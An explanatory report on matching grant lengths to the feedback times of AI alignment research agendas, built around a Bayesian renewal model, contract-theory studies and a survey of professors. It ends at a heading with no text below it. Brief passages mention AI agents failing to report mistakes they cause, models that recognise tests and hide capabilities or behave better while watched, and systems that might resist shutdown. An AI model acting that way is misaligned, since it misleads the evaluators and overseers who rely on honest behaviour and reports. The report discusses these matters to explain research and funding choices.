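# Grant length and feedback time in AI alignment research

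## Grant length and feedback time: the basic terms

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million created by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the goal as systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". AI companies pay for much of this research, but many researchers outside them live on grants, often for a year at a time. Some can show within months whether their work is going well and others need many years, but a one-year grant gives them all the same amount of time.

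Take two researchers, both invented, each with a one-year grant.

One researcher is building an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, to measure how often AI agents report their own mistakes. She writes two hundred small programming jobs, each designed so that the agent will probably break something, and counts how many of the final reports mention the breakage. She has the jobs by spring and scores for six models by summer. By autumn, a team at another university has rerun her code and found out whether it gives the same numbers.

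The other is looking for a definition of agency. Most people would call a chess program an agent more readily than they would a thermostat, but there is no agreed mathematical statement of the difference. With a good definition, he could try to prove things about every system that meets it, such as when it would resist being switched off. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the daily work as reading mathematics books, pacing around, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair has never felt the need to run an experiment, and says that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

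Near the end of the year, the evaluator can send her funder the test, the scores, a paper and the other team's replication. A funder with no special knowledge can see from these that she did what she set out to do. The theorist has two blog posts, a theorem about a toy case and a folder of definitions that looked promising until he found a counterexample. His work so far doesn't show whether he is a year away from an important result or will never get one, and he may not know himself.

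### Five kinds of alignment research

In AI alignment, an agenda is a line of research with a shared problem, a shared method and an account of how success would help. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts technical work into dozens of agendas, but five broad kinds are enough for a discussion of grant length.

**Evaluations** are tests of what AI systems can do or tend to do. The website *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 34 papers on tests for particular capabilities and another 13 on autonomy, meaning how well a system completes long, complex tasks by itself.

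**Interpretability** is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In its ambitious form, researchers try to break a neural network into components, describe what each one computes, and test those descriptions by intervening on the components. A more modest form doesn't attempt a full explanation and uses lightweight tools, such as a detector that flags likely deception from the network's internal activity.

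**Scalable oversight** covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Another method splits a hard judgement into many small ones that people or weaker systems can make.

**Learning theory applied to neural networks** is the mathematics of how training produces the final network. Researchers in one branch look for sudden structural changes during training. They hope to predict when dangerous capabilities will emerge, and to intervene before deceptive behaviour or bad values become fixed.

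**Agent foundations** is the mathematical and conceptual study of goals, reasoning and decisions in idealised agents. As Arb Research summarises it, the plan is to understand agents rigorously and work out which kinds of safe system are impossible and what the possible ones require. The final step, using that theory to design safe AI, is a long way off.

These kinds differ in how outsiders can judge them, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the differences in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Some research aims to change a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks, and anyone can check the number. Other research resembles ordinary science, where people argue about what an experiment means but can settle much of the argument with another experiment or mathematics. People can judge what Carlsmith calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about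 it, with no answer to look up afterwards. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, and points out that people still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

An agenda that needs a patient funder at first can suit an impatient one a few years later. Carlsmith counts the early proposals for scalable oversight, including debate, as conceptual work, and notes that researchers could test some of these ideas once AI systems grew more capable.

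### Three clocks

"How long does this research take?" has at least three answers, and people often mix them up.

The shortest time is the time to a first output, such as a blog post, a workshop paper or released code. Almost any competent researcher can produce one within a year, whatever the agenda. Arb Research's 2025 review lists ten outputs for agent foundations, including Altair's post.

The time to a checkable result is how long a project takes to produce a proof, experiment, prediction or refutation that someone outside the project can verify. This interval matters most to a funder because it largely determines the feedback time, which is the time from starting work to having evidence an outsider can use to judge whether the approach is sound.

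The word "largely" is needed because a result can be correct and still leave the approach in doubt. If the theorist proves a theorem about his definition of agency, a mathematician can confirm the proof in a week, and a computer perhaps sooner, but that won't show whether the definition fits the AI systems people are worried about. An anonymous commenter under Altair's post argued that someone who cannot think of a relevant experiment can go on proving correct theorems forever and never find out that they describe the wrong thing. Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of ideas that came from thinking first, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments. The reply was that such ideas succeeded only because scientists went on to test them. For someone deciding on a grant, the two sides are closer than they sound, since good ideas can come from thinking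 alone and the confirmation may come long after the grant ends.

Evaluations have a milder version of the same problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats models that can recognise a test as a major practical problem for safety testing. Such a model may hide a capability, or behave better than it would in real use. A second team could then replicate the evaluator's scores and be wrong in the same way. Her feedback time is therefore a little longer than the replication makes it look, though still far shorter than the theorist's.

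The longest feedback time is the time until the work affects how people build AI systems. An evaluation can have this effect quickly, since a developer can use a good test in its next decision about releasing a model. Fundamental research can take much longer. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research. A footnote in its *Request for Proposals* says that early fundamental work in any field often takes many years or even decades to yield usable techniques.

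An agenda can therefore be fast on the first clock and slow on the last. Agent foundations produces posts every few weeks, but the date of any safe design is unknown. Interpretability also looks fast from a distance. Arb Research lists 44 outputs for 2025 on sparse coding alone, a family of methods that tries to separate a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Yet Open Philanthropy judged in the same year that real-world applications of interpretability were still limited, and that researchers had found few cases where it beat methods that ignore a model's internals. Arb's list for Google DeepMind includes a team's report of negative results with sparse coding on practical tasks, along with a decision to give it lower priority. That report was also a checkable result, and a funder would have learned much more from it than from the number of papers.

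A paper count is a surrogate endpoint, a term from medicine for an early measure that stands in for the outcome that matters when that outcome takes too long to observe. Funders of slow research can hardly avoid surrogates. A surrogate becomes misleading when it follows the first clock but people treat it as evidence about the third.

### From application to renewal

In Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, for example, applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which staff expected to answer within two weeks. If staff liked the idea, they asked for a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget, and advised sending it within six weeks. Small grants then usually required only a short video call, while large ones involved more questions. Staff tried to decide within roughly two months of receiving the full proposal, and paid once the legal checks were complete.

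Together, those steps take nearly four months. If the researcher later needs more money, the funder holds a renewal review to decide, on the evidence so far, whether to continue the funding. *Request for Proposals: AI Governance*, a parallel call for work on AI policy, offers one or two years of funding with the possibility of renewal or expansion "based on project success", so someone has to judge success before the first grant ends.

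Having to apply for renewal before a grant ends puts slow work at a disadvantage. Suppose a researcher on a twelve-month grant has to repeat the whole application process and cannot afford a gap in pay. They have to apply at about month eight, so they have only eight months of evidence to include, minus the time spent writing the application. Many renewals are surely simpler than this, and funders can move much faster when they want to. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions a $10 million grant that staff approved 12 days after the first conversation. But a researcher who does not know which process to expect has to plan for the slow one.

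A funder can make the deadline less strict with a staged grant, which guarantees some of the money and pays the rest only if stated conditions are met. The theorist might get two guaranteed years of funding, and a third year if by the end of the second he has either proved his main conjecture or clearly explained what blocks it.

It also matters whether "length" means the length of one grant or the length of support a researcher can expect. The funding horizon is how long a researcher can count on money before needing a renewal. Actual support often lasts far longer. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, had four years of support from Coefficient Giving before its grantmakers recommended a three-year renewal in 2026. Together these make seven years, but Epoch's staff could never count on all seven at once. Timaeus, a group working on learning theory, started with $143,000 in August 2023.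 According to *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post by the funding platform Manifund, it later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received $160 million. The post is about Manifund's successes, so it doesn't show what usually happens after a small first grant.

Others stop when their first applications for more funding are refused. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is by an independent researcher who had nine months of funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then turned down applications for more, and the researcher knew of no other promising source and left the field. One refusal can matter so much partly because most people's money in the field came, directly or indirectly, from Open Philanthropy, according to a commenter on *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*. The same commenter credits Open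 Philanthropy with giving organisations "exit grants" when it stops supporting them, which gives them time to look for other funding.

Some people fall between these cases. Ryan Carey describes them in *ryancarey's shortform*, on the forum of the effective altruism movement, a source of much alignment funding. Carey writes that individuals, even very capable ones, normally get about twelve months of funding, and that some who have gone years without a refusal still have to apply every year. Their grants add up to years of support, but they have to decide whether to start a three-year project with a horizon of only one year.

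Grants also matter more for some agendas than for others. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million contribution to The Alignment Project, says that labs like OpenAI are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It also says that the company wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the labs. If research does divide that way, a disproportionate share of the work with the longest feedback times falls to people whose funding runs out soonest.

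### Two questions

One practical question is what grant length suits each research agenda. A year may be long enough for an evaluation but too short to develop a theory of agency. A one-year grant may still be a good first grant for the theory if the funder knows what a promising first year looks like.

The other question is whether a mismatch between grant length and feedback time biases the field towards work with fast feedback. Short grants do not necessarily cause this bias. A funder who understands slow work can renew it every year on thin evidence, and then the main drawbacks are paperwork and worry. The bias appears only if reviewers drop slow projects that deserved to continue, researchers choose faster projects because they expect this, or people drawn to slow work give up and leave. Any of these would leave few people doing slow research, but so would funders correctly concluding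 that most slow research was not making progress. Counting the people who do slow research therefore cannot show whether the bias exists. The counts are also skewed, since Arb Research says that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the sort that people can already write papers about.

A clean test would randomly assign alignment researchers grants of different lengths and track what they work on. No such study has turned up, though one may exist. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers who about 125 alignment researchers are and what they think, but the survey did not change anyone's funding. The closest study is *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), which varied the length of hypothetical grants presented to academics in general. The other sources on the two questions are even less direct: a formal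 model, studies of slow projects in medicine and public science, the track records of particular research agendas, the terms funders offer, and the arguments of people who have given or needed grants.

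## A simple model of reviewing slow research too early

Suppose the evaluator and the theorist both reach the end of a one-year grant with no checkable result. That should count heavily against the evaluator and only slightly against the theorist. A small model shows how large the difference is and how it affects researchers who expect the review. Its numbers are illustrative, and most were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

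### What an empty year tells a funder

In this model, every agenda is either sound or unsound. A sound agenda produces its first checkable result after a random wait that averages τ months, and an unsound one never produces any. The funder reviews the work at month T and sees only whether a result has arrived.

The model also needs a pattern for the wait. In the simplest one, a sound agenda has the same chance of producing its first result in any given month, however long people have already worked on it. Statisticians call this exponential waiting. It implies that a sound agenda still has nothing to show at month T with probability

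e^(−T/τ)

where e is about 2.718. Let evaluation agendas have a mean wait of 6 months and theory agendas a mean wait of 48. At a 12-month review, a sound evaluation agenda still has no result 14% of the time, and a sound theory agenda 78% of the time.

The funder needs to reason in the other direction, from the missing result to the chance that the agenda is sound. Bayes' rule does this. If p is the probability of soundness that the funder started with, the probability after T months of nothing is

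p·e^(−T/τ) ÷ [p·e^(−T/τ) + (1 − p)]

For example, if 30 of 100 evaluation agendas are sound, about 4 of those 30 will have no result after a year, along with all 70 unsound ones. An agenda with no result then has a 4 in 74 chance of being sound, or about 5%. With the same mix of theory agendas, about 23 of the 30 sound ones will have no result after a year, so a theory agenda with no result has a 23 in 93 chance of being sound, or about 25%.

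Only the ratio of T to τ matters here, so eight years without results would lower the funder's belief in the theory agenda to the same level as one such year would for the evaluation agenda. Belief in the theory agenda would fall from 30% to 25% after one year, 21% after two, 17% after three and 14% after four.

So annual reviews are harmless if the funder knows both mean waits and uses them to update its beliefs. It stops funding the evaluator, keeps funding the theorist, and nobody has a reason to switch. In practice, a funder has to guess how slow an agenda is, and anyone whose project has stalled has a reason to call it slow. If the funder thinks a sound agenda is equally likely to be fast or slow, a year without results lowers its belief that the agenda is sound from 30% to 16%. That is too low for the theorist and too high for the evaluator. An easy partial remedy is for applicants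 to write down, before funding starts, when they expect a first result.

### Why the researcher switches

Many funders will find it simpler to renew only the agendas that have produced a result. Under that rule, a sound agenda survives its review with probability 1 − e^(−T/τ), which gives the following values.

| Months of work under review | Sound evaluation agenda | Sound theory agenda | Ratio |
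|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 12% | 5.4 |
| 12 | 86% | 22% | 3.9 |
| 24 | 98% | 39% | 2.5 |
| 48 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |

With a review at 12 months, the fast agenda is 3.9 times as likely as the slow one to win renewal. With a review at 48 months, it is 1.6 times as likely. This ratio approaches 8, the slow agenda's mean wait divided by the fast one's, as the review moves earlier, and approaches 1 as it moves later.

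Suppose a researcher is choosing between the two agendas and thinks each has a 30% chance of being sound. With a one-year grant, her chance of renewal is 26% with the evaluation agenda and 7% with the theory. Even if she were certain that the theory was sound, her chance with it would be only 22%, so the evaluation agenda would still be the safer choice, although it is probably unsound. With a four-year grant, the same certainty would make the theory safer, with a 63% chance of renewal compared to 30% for the evaluation agenda.

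Economists reached this conclusion about companies long ago. Von Thadden (1995), in *Long-Term Contracts, Short-Term Investment and Monitoring*, shows that firms can become short-sighted when they fear that outside investors will end a project early, even if both sides are free to sign long contracts. This happens because the firm knows things the investor doesn't. In his model, monitoring can correct the bias, which suggests that a grantmaker who can read the theorist's notebooks might do as much good as a longer grant. Other economists have made a similar argument about drug firms and tested it on data.

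### Application lead time

Having to apply for renewal early widens the relative gap between the two agendas. In *Should we fund people for more years at a time?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the one-year grants that Carey describes, one former grantee recalls needing something to show after about six months. In the model, a review of only six months' work lowers the theorist's chance of having a result from 22% to 12%, and the evaluator's from 86% to 63%. The evaluator's chance is then 5.4 times the theorist's, up from 3.9 times. If the researcher can wait until month eight to apply, as Open Philanthropy's 2025 timetable would have allowed, it is 4.8 times.

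On a four-year grant, the same six months of lead time only raises the ratio from 1.6 to 1.7. Lead time is the same number of months however long the grant is, so it harms short grants most.

Funders could shorten the lead time without changing the length of the grant. People in the forum discussion disagreed about how much shorter it could get. One had seen reviewers take three to six months "across the board". Another put the median response of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the same movement, at about four weeks, and said the hard part was the slowest cases. A quick decision doesn't always bring quick money. The former grantee got an answer from one programme within a week but still hadn't been paid two months later. This grantee would rather have reliable dates than fast ones, and suggested bridging loans for people whose payment is late. In the model, a dependable loan works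 as well as a fast decision, since either lets the researcher apply later and show more work.

### What long grants cost

The model so far leaves out the cost of grants, which makes long ones look like an easy choice. Suppose a funder backs ten theory agendas at $200,000 a year each, and three of them (30%, as before) are sound.

With one-year reviews, the funder spends $2 million. Each of the three sound agendas has a 22% chance of producing a result in time, so the funder identifies 0.66 of them on average, at about $3.0 million each. With four-year reviews, the funder spends $8 million and identifies 1.9 on average, at about $4.2 million each.

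This happens because exponential waiting times make the first year of funding the most valuable. A sound agenda that hasn't produced a result is no closer to one in year four than in year one, and by then the funder has more reason to think it unsound. The funder would do better to spend the $8 million on four new batches of ten agendas, each funded for one year, and find 2.7 sound agendas on average. Someone in the forum discussion made the same argument about people, saying that a funder with $300,000 who promises all of it to one senior researcher for three years gives up the chance to back a better newcomer in years two and three.

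However, fresh batches require new agendas, and there may not be forty serious theories of agency that need funding. If only the same ten agendas exist, a funder using one-year reviews drops more than two of the three sound ones, and has to decide whether finding another 1.2 sound agendas is worth a further $6 million.

Applications also cost money. *Contract Duration and the Costs of Market Transactions*, an economic study of US federal supply contracts, treats the best contract length as a balance between the cost of choosing a supplier again and the cost of being stuck with a bad one. Adding a month's money for every application, to cover the applicant's and reviewers' time, raises the figures to $3.3 million with one-year reviews and $4.3 million with four-year ones, so the short grants are still cheaper.

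The result does not hold for every waiting pattern. Suppose that no theory agenda can produce anything checkable in its first two years, because the researcher must first find the right definitions, and that the wait after that is exponential with a mean of two years. The overall mean is still four years, but one-year reviews now identify none of the sound agendas, however much is spent. Four-year reviews identify exactly as many as before, at the same $4.2 million each. Three-year reviews cost $5.1 million per sound agenda identified and five-year reviews cost $4.3 million, so four years is close to the cheapest length.

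If nobody could have had a result in the first two years, a first year without results gives the funder no new evidence, so its belief should stay at 30%.

So a funder has to ask when an agenda's earliest result could come, as well as how long the agenda takes on average. A researcher who tries a new interpretability experiment every few weeks may have a roughly steady chance of success from the start, and a series of short grants could suit her even if her average wait is long. The theorist, who needs a definition before he can prove a theorem, is closer to the delayed pattern, so short grants can't test his agenda.

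### When should a funder give up?

Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, study nearly the same model, with an investor and an entrepreneur in place of the funder and the researcher. A good project succeeds at a constant rate while it is funded, a bad one never succeeds, and both sides update by Bayes' rule. Bergemann and Hege say the problem also arises for research foundations deciding when to renew a grant.

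They first work out that an ideal funder would keep paying until the probability that the project is good falls to c/R, where R is the value of success and c is the average cost of bringing a good project to success. For the theory agenda, c is $800,000, or four years at $200,000 a year. If the funder values a sound theory's first result at $8 million, the cutoff is 10%. If the probability starts at 30% and a good project's chance of success stays constant over time, it reaches the cutoff after about 5.4 years with no result.

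Bergemann and Hege then let the entrepreneur divert the money to private use or, equivalently, put in little effort. Success would end the funding, so she has some reason to delay it. To keep her working, the deal has to leave her enough of the eventual winnings, which leaves less for the investor. When the investor can see what she does but can't enforce it in a contract, funding ends by the time belief has fallen to 2c/R, twice the ideal cutoff. In the example, that means stopping at 20%, after only 2.2 years of paid work. The rate of payment also falls very low before funding ends.

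Bergemann and Hege's most surprising result is that arm's-length funding is better overall than close monitoring. An investor who monitors the project closely knows what happened to the money but can't credibly refuse another round, so the entrepreneur expects one and has less reason to finish. An arm's-length investor knows less but is effectively committed to a final date. This result is in tension with von Thadden's case for monitoring, and with a suggestion in the forum discussion that close relationships with grantmakers would do more good than grants of three years or longer.

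It is doubtful how much of this carries over to alignment. A theorist who left a better-paid job to prove theorems about agency probably isn't prolonging the grant for personal enjoyment, and charitable funders don't take a share of the proceeds. But a funder may still worry that an honest researcher will always ask for one more year. Agreeing on a final end date in advance can ease that worry enough for the funder to offer a longer grant.

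### Four ways to write the grant

A funder who wants to be patient with the theorist can write the grant in several ways. The table below compares four of them with one-year grants, using the same ten theory agendas. The amounts include only the money in each grant, not any later renewal.

| Design | Money spent | Sound agendas found, steady chance | Sound agendas found, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
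| One-year grant | $2.0m | 0.7 | 0 |
| One long grant of four years | $8.0m | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Staged grant: two years, then two more after a milestone | $6.2m | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Rolling renewal: a year's notice after three empty years | $8.0m | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Tapering grant: one year, then a year at a fifth of the money | $2.4m | 0.8 | 0 |

**One long grant** is the simplest arrangement, and it protects the researcher if the funder runs out of money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, use "financing risk" to mean the danger that a healthy project dies because nobody has money when it needs the next round. Paying more at the start reduces this risk but gives up the option of stopping, which is worth most for the most innovative projects.

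Losing the option to stop early can change which projects get a first grant. In his theory of rewarding early failure, Manso recommends tolerance to encourage people to explore. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, agree that tolerance makes people more willing to try radical ideas, but point out that it makes funders less willing to pay for them. The waiting-time model gives the same result. If success is worth $8 million and the chance of it is constant over time, a one-year trial of a theory agenda is worth the money when the agenda has at least an 11% chance of being sound. A four-year commitment needs 16%. A funder that offers only four-year grants would turn away an agenda with a 12% chance, while one that offers one-year trials would try it. With the two-year delay, a one-year trial is useless, so this objection to long grants is weaker for the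 agendas that most need them.

People may also put in too little effort. *Building Reputation for Contract Renewal* (Iossa and Rey, 2013) finds that incentives strengthen and performance improves as a contract nears its end. It also finds that, contrary to the usual advice, short contracts can be best when investment has lasting effects.

**A staged grant** keeps some of the funder's ability to stop early. The table assumes a milestone at the end of year two that 90% of sound agendas pass and 40% of unsound ones do. For the theorist, the milestone might be a definition that handles a list of agreed test cases. Nearly half of the agendas that pass are sound. In the delayed version, adding the milestone lowers the cost per sound agenda from $4.2 million to $3.6 million.

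The saving depends on having a good milestone. If sound agendas pass only 70% of the time, the cost rises to $4.5 million, and the funder would have done better to pay for all four years without checking a milestone. If the milestone is a finished result, a staged grant works the same way as a two-year grant and finds nothing in the delayed version of the model. Milestones are easier to judge in the theory of startup finance. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* gives building a prototype as its typical milestone, and it's usually clear whether a prototype works.

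Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study the harder case where only the researcher can see intermediate progress. The best contract in their model guarantees funding until a soft deadline. A researcher who reports progress by then gets a fairly short, firm deadline for finishing. One who doesn't goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at random, at a constant rate, until the researcher reports progress. Few grantmakers would want to explain random termination to their grantees, but a guaranteed period followed by a deadline that depends on progress would be easy to copy.

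**Rolling renewal with notice** has no fixed end date. In this model, the grant continues until one year after the funder gives notice. It matches the four-year grant in the table because the funder gives notice after three years without results and pays for the fourth. But if someone refutes the agenda at month 18, the funder can stop paying by month 30 instead of month 48, which saves $300,000.

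It also gives the researcher a steadier planning horizon. *Contracting on Time* (Guriev and Kvasov, 2005) explains the problem with fixed terms using the example of a supplier who has to decide how much to invest in serving one buyer. If nine months is the right length for a contract signed in January, by February it gives only eight months of protection, and the supplier invests too little. The two sides can fix this by constantly signing new contracts, or by using what the paper calls an evergreen contract, which runs indefinitely unless the buyer gives advance notice. Grants don't involve the haggling over price that drives the paper's result, but the time left on a fixed-term grant shrinks in the same way. A researcher on a series of one-year grants has an average of six months of pay ahead and regularly has none, while a researcher guaranteed a year's notice always has at least a year.

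Participants in the forum discussion had reached similar ideas without the theory. One proposed monthly grants that recur by default, with regular updates from the grantee. Another wanted longer grants that either side could end with notice. A third remarked that many people prefer a job with two weeks' notice to a one-year contract, even though the contract gives more legal security, because they expect the job to continue.

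A funder needs savings to make this promise. Promising ten researchers a year's notice ties up $2 million, but the person who proposed monthly grants said that most funders in the movement raise money only for the coming year. A funder that gives notice can also still end a grant too early. If it gives notice after every empty first year, the theorist gets two years in total, which is too short in the delayed version.

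**A tapering grant** pays less as it ends. The version in the table follows a suggestion from the forum discussion that a funder who gives an organisation $1 million for one year should automatically give it $200,000 for the next. In the same proportion, the theorist would get $200,000 followed by $40,000. If work is proportional to money, the extra $40,000 funds about ten more weeks, and the chance that a sound agenda produces a result rises only from 22% to 26%.

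It mainly helps with lead time. A theorist who can live on the smaller payment for six months can apply at month 12 with a full year's work to show, and the evaluator's advantage drops back from 5.4 to 3.9. In *Designing Deadlines*, Madsen (2022) gives a different reason for payments that shrink over time. He studies an expert who knows more than the organisation about how much of a project remains and would like to stay employed. The best contract in his model combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as it approaches, so the expert loses money by dragging out the work.

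### Work that a reviewer can measure

A researcher can please a reviewer without abandoning the theory altogether. Suppose the theorist gives half of each week to a small evaluation, and that halving his effort doubles the mean wait on both agendas. If each still has an independent 30% chance of being sound, his chance of having some result after a year rises from 7% to 22%. But the mean wait for a sound theory also rises, from four years to eight. A survey of the field would probably still count him as an agent foundations researcher.

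The standard theory of this kind of shift is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their best-known example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers have limited attention, and tests measure basic skills much better than curiosity or clear writing. A bonus for test scores may make teachers work harder, but it also moves their attention away from whatever the tests leave out.

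Their formula for how strongly to reward the measurable task has this numerator:

B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value of a little more measurable work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasurable work. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasurable work someone gives up for each extra unit of measurable work. The reward should therefore shrink as the neglected work becomes more valuable or easier to crowd out. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it can even be best to offer no reward, using the example of a building contractor who divides his hours between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and good advice, which the homeowner can't. If the job is worthless without the care, the best contract is a flat fee. The proof assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus, which is probably true of most people who study agent foundations.

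Grant renewal is a very strong incentive for a researcher whose pay stops without it. Azoulay and Li (2022) say in *Scientific Grant Funding* that such incentives work best when the funder knows what behaviour it wants and can measure it. If the funder counts publications, scientists may spend time rescuing weak projects to get a paper when they should accept the failure and move on. They may also choose safer work from the start.

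Applicants face a version of the same problem before they get a grant. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that if impact and ease of explanation are unrelated, only 1% of projects will satisfy a funder who wants the top 10% for both. The same commenter suggested paying motivated people a basic income for several years and letting them choose their own work. This resembles the contractor's flat fee. It would be a good idea for researchers whose judgement the funder already trusts, but a poor way to find out whom to trust.

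Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. The first job can then have strong incentives without anyone neglecting the second. A funder could do the same by running separate programmes for evaluations and theory, so that the theorist's application never competes with applications that report benchmark scores. Splitting one person's week between the two, as the theorist did, is close to the worst arrangement, because that person keeps shifting time to the measurable work.

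### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is partial progress. A real reviewer can show the theorist's unfinished work to other mathematicians. Suppose they are impressed by half of the sound agendas and a quarter of the unsound ones. If they are impressed, the funder's belief that the agenda is sound rises from 30% to 46%, and if not, it falls to 22%. Even this weak signal changes the funder's belief more than a first year without results, which lowered it only to 25%. Money spent on good reviewers may therefore help slow research as much as money spent on longer grants, provided the reviewers' opinions are even slightly informative. Carlsmith's doubts about how well people judge conceptual research apply to that condition.

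Feng, Westerfield and colleagues model projects in which progress can also go backwards, so a contractor who was nearly finished may need much more time. After a late setback, the sponsor randomises between cancelling the project and extending it, so a project can run far past its schedule and still be cancelled. A theorist who finds a counterexample to his central definition in year three has had this kind of setback, and a model that includes only whether a result has arrived doesn't distinguish him from someone who has made no progress.

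The model also assumes that unsound agendas never produce checkable results, but some produce refutations. If they did so as quickly as sound agendas produced successes, a year without results would not be evidence about soundness, however fast the agenda. A funder that renewed researchers' grants after a clear refutation, perhaps to work on something else, would also give them less reason to avoid risky work. An unsound theory can also yield a correct theorem about the wrong object, and a funder that renews grants based on results would then mistakenly keep funding the work.

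Finally, the model assumes that a result in year eight is worth as much as one in year two. If advanced AI sets a deadline for alignment research, that assumption is wrong, and the slow agenda loses value even if it is sound.

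## A survey experiment on what researchers would do with longer grants

Many funders believe that longer grants make scientists bolder. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, gave this reason for introducing seven-year appointments, and the US National Institutes of Health hoped for the same effect when it tried longer grants. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, the economists Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tested this by asking thousands of professors what they would do with imaginary grants of different lengths. The answers somewhat support the worry that short grants make researchers hurry, but the effects are small.

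### Who answered

Myers and Tham collected about 264,000 email addresses of professors at roughly 150 US universities and other institutions with large research budgets. They emailed a random half, 131,672 people, between October 2022 and March 2023, and 4,388 finished the survey, a response rate of 3.3%. The analysis covers the 4,175 who were professors and spent at least some time on research. Medicine and health had the most respondents, 1,165, while engineering, mathematics and related fields had 703. Of the whole sample, 59% had tenure, which is close to a permanent job.

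Because so few professors replied, those who did could be unusual. Their publications and grants were similar to those of other professors, and the salaries they reported mostly matched public records. Myers and Tham also randomly varied the rewards and reminders they used to encourage people to take part. Among professors who got neither, 1.9% replied, compared to 4.5% of those who got two kinds of reward and two reminders. If the professors who replied only with more encouragement had given different answers, those who never replied would probably differ too. Myers and Tham found little sign of such a difference, although more than 95% of professors didn't reply even with the most encouragement.

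### Less hurry, but little more risk

Each professor imagined having just received a grant. The survey randomly set its value between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make in their research. Because grant length was random, professors assigned hypothetical ten-year grants were, on average, similar to those assigned two-year grants.

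The table shows the share of respondents who picked each change and the effect of doubling the grant's length or value, converted from the estimates in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*.

| Change to research | Share choosing it | Effect of doubling length | Effect of doubling money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 points | +1.8 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
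| Increase speed | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of these ten effects remain statistically significant after a correction for running ten tests: the two on speed, and the effect of money on ongoing projects. Doubling the length of a grant lowers the share of researchers who would use it to work faster from 36% to about 32%. Extending a grant from two years to ten lowers that share by about nine percentage points. Myers and Tham take this as a sign that much of the racing in science is for funding.

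This comes closer than anything else in the survey to the worry about alignment grants, but working faster is different from choosing work with fast feedback. The theorist could rush his search for a definition of agency without switching to evaluations. The survey had no option for taking on a project whose results will come late, and "riskier" isn't a good substitute, since a two-week experiment can be very risky and a ten-year measurement project quite safe.

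Everyone had to pick exactly two changes, so the 3.9 points that speed loses must go to the other four. Split four ways, the gains are each too small to distinguish from chance. For risk, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 3.0 for each doubling of grant length, so a large average effect is unlikely, at least on what professors say they would do.

The professors would use larger grants to expand what they were already doing. This surprised Myers and Tham, because studies of companies had suggested that spare cash encourages exploration. One possible explanation is that a new project needs scarce resources, such as a postdoc with the right skills, which a bigger budget can't quickly supply. This may not apply to theorists who work alone, since they need such resources less.

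Myers and Tham illustrate the size of these effects with the National Institutes of Health's Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, whose grants run about 30% longer than the agency's standard grants and pay roughly 15% less. They estimate that this difference would change the share of researchers choosing any one strategy by about one percentage point. Changing a share by ten points would take about eight more years or $2 million more.

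### Job security and grant length

The average effect on risk combines different results for professors with and without tenure. When Myers and Tham estimated the two groups separately, doubling a grant's length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about three points among tenured professors and lowered it by nearly four among the others. The estimate of the fall is noisy, so it is safer to conclude only that longer grants did not make untenured professors more likely to choose riskier projects.

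Myers and Tham conclude that job security and grant length are complements, meaning that each is worth more when a researcher also has the other. A long grant gives little freedom to someone who may lose their job years before it ends. On average, untenured professors on the tenure track were about two and a half years from their tenure decision, and professors outside that track had contracts of about the same length.

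The waiting-time model leads to the same conclusion. A sound theory agenda in the model has a 71% chance of producing a checkable result within five years and a 92% chance within ten, so a tenured theorist gains a lot from the longer grant. An untenured theorist whose university reviews him after 30 months has a 46% chance of having a result by then, whichever grant he holds. To help him, a funder would have to change the date of the review or offer a salary that does not depend on it.

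Tenure was not randomly assigned, though. Tenured professors are usually older and better known, and they may have more equipment and money, any of which could make a risky project easier to bear. At an average grant, about 59% of them chose riskier projects, compared to 47% of the others. That gap is several times larger than the effect of doubling a grant's length for either group.

### The price of an extra year

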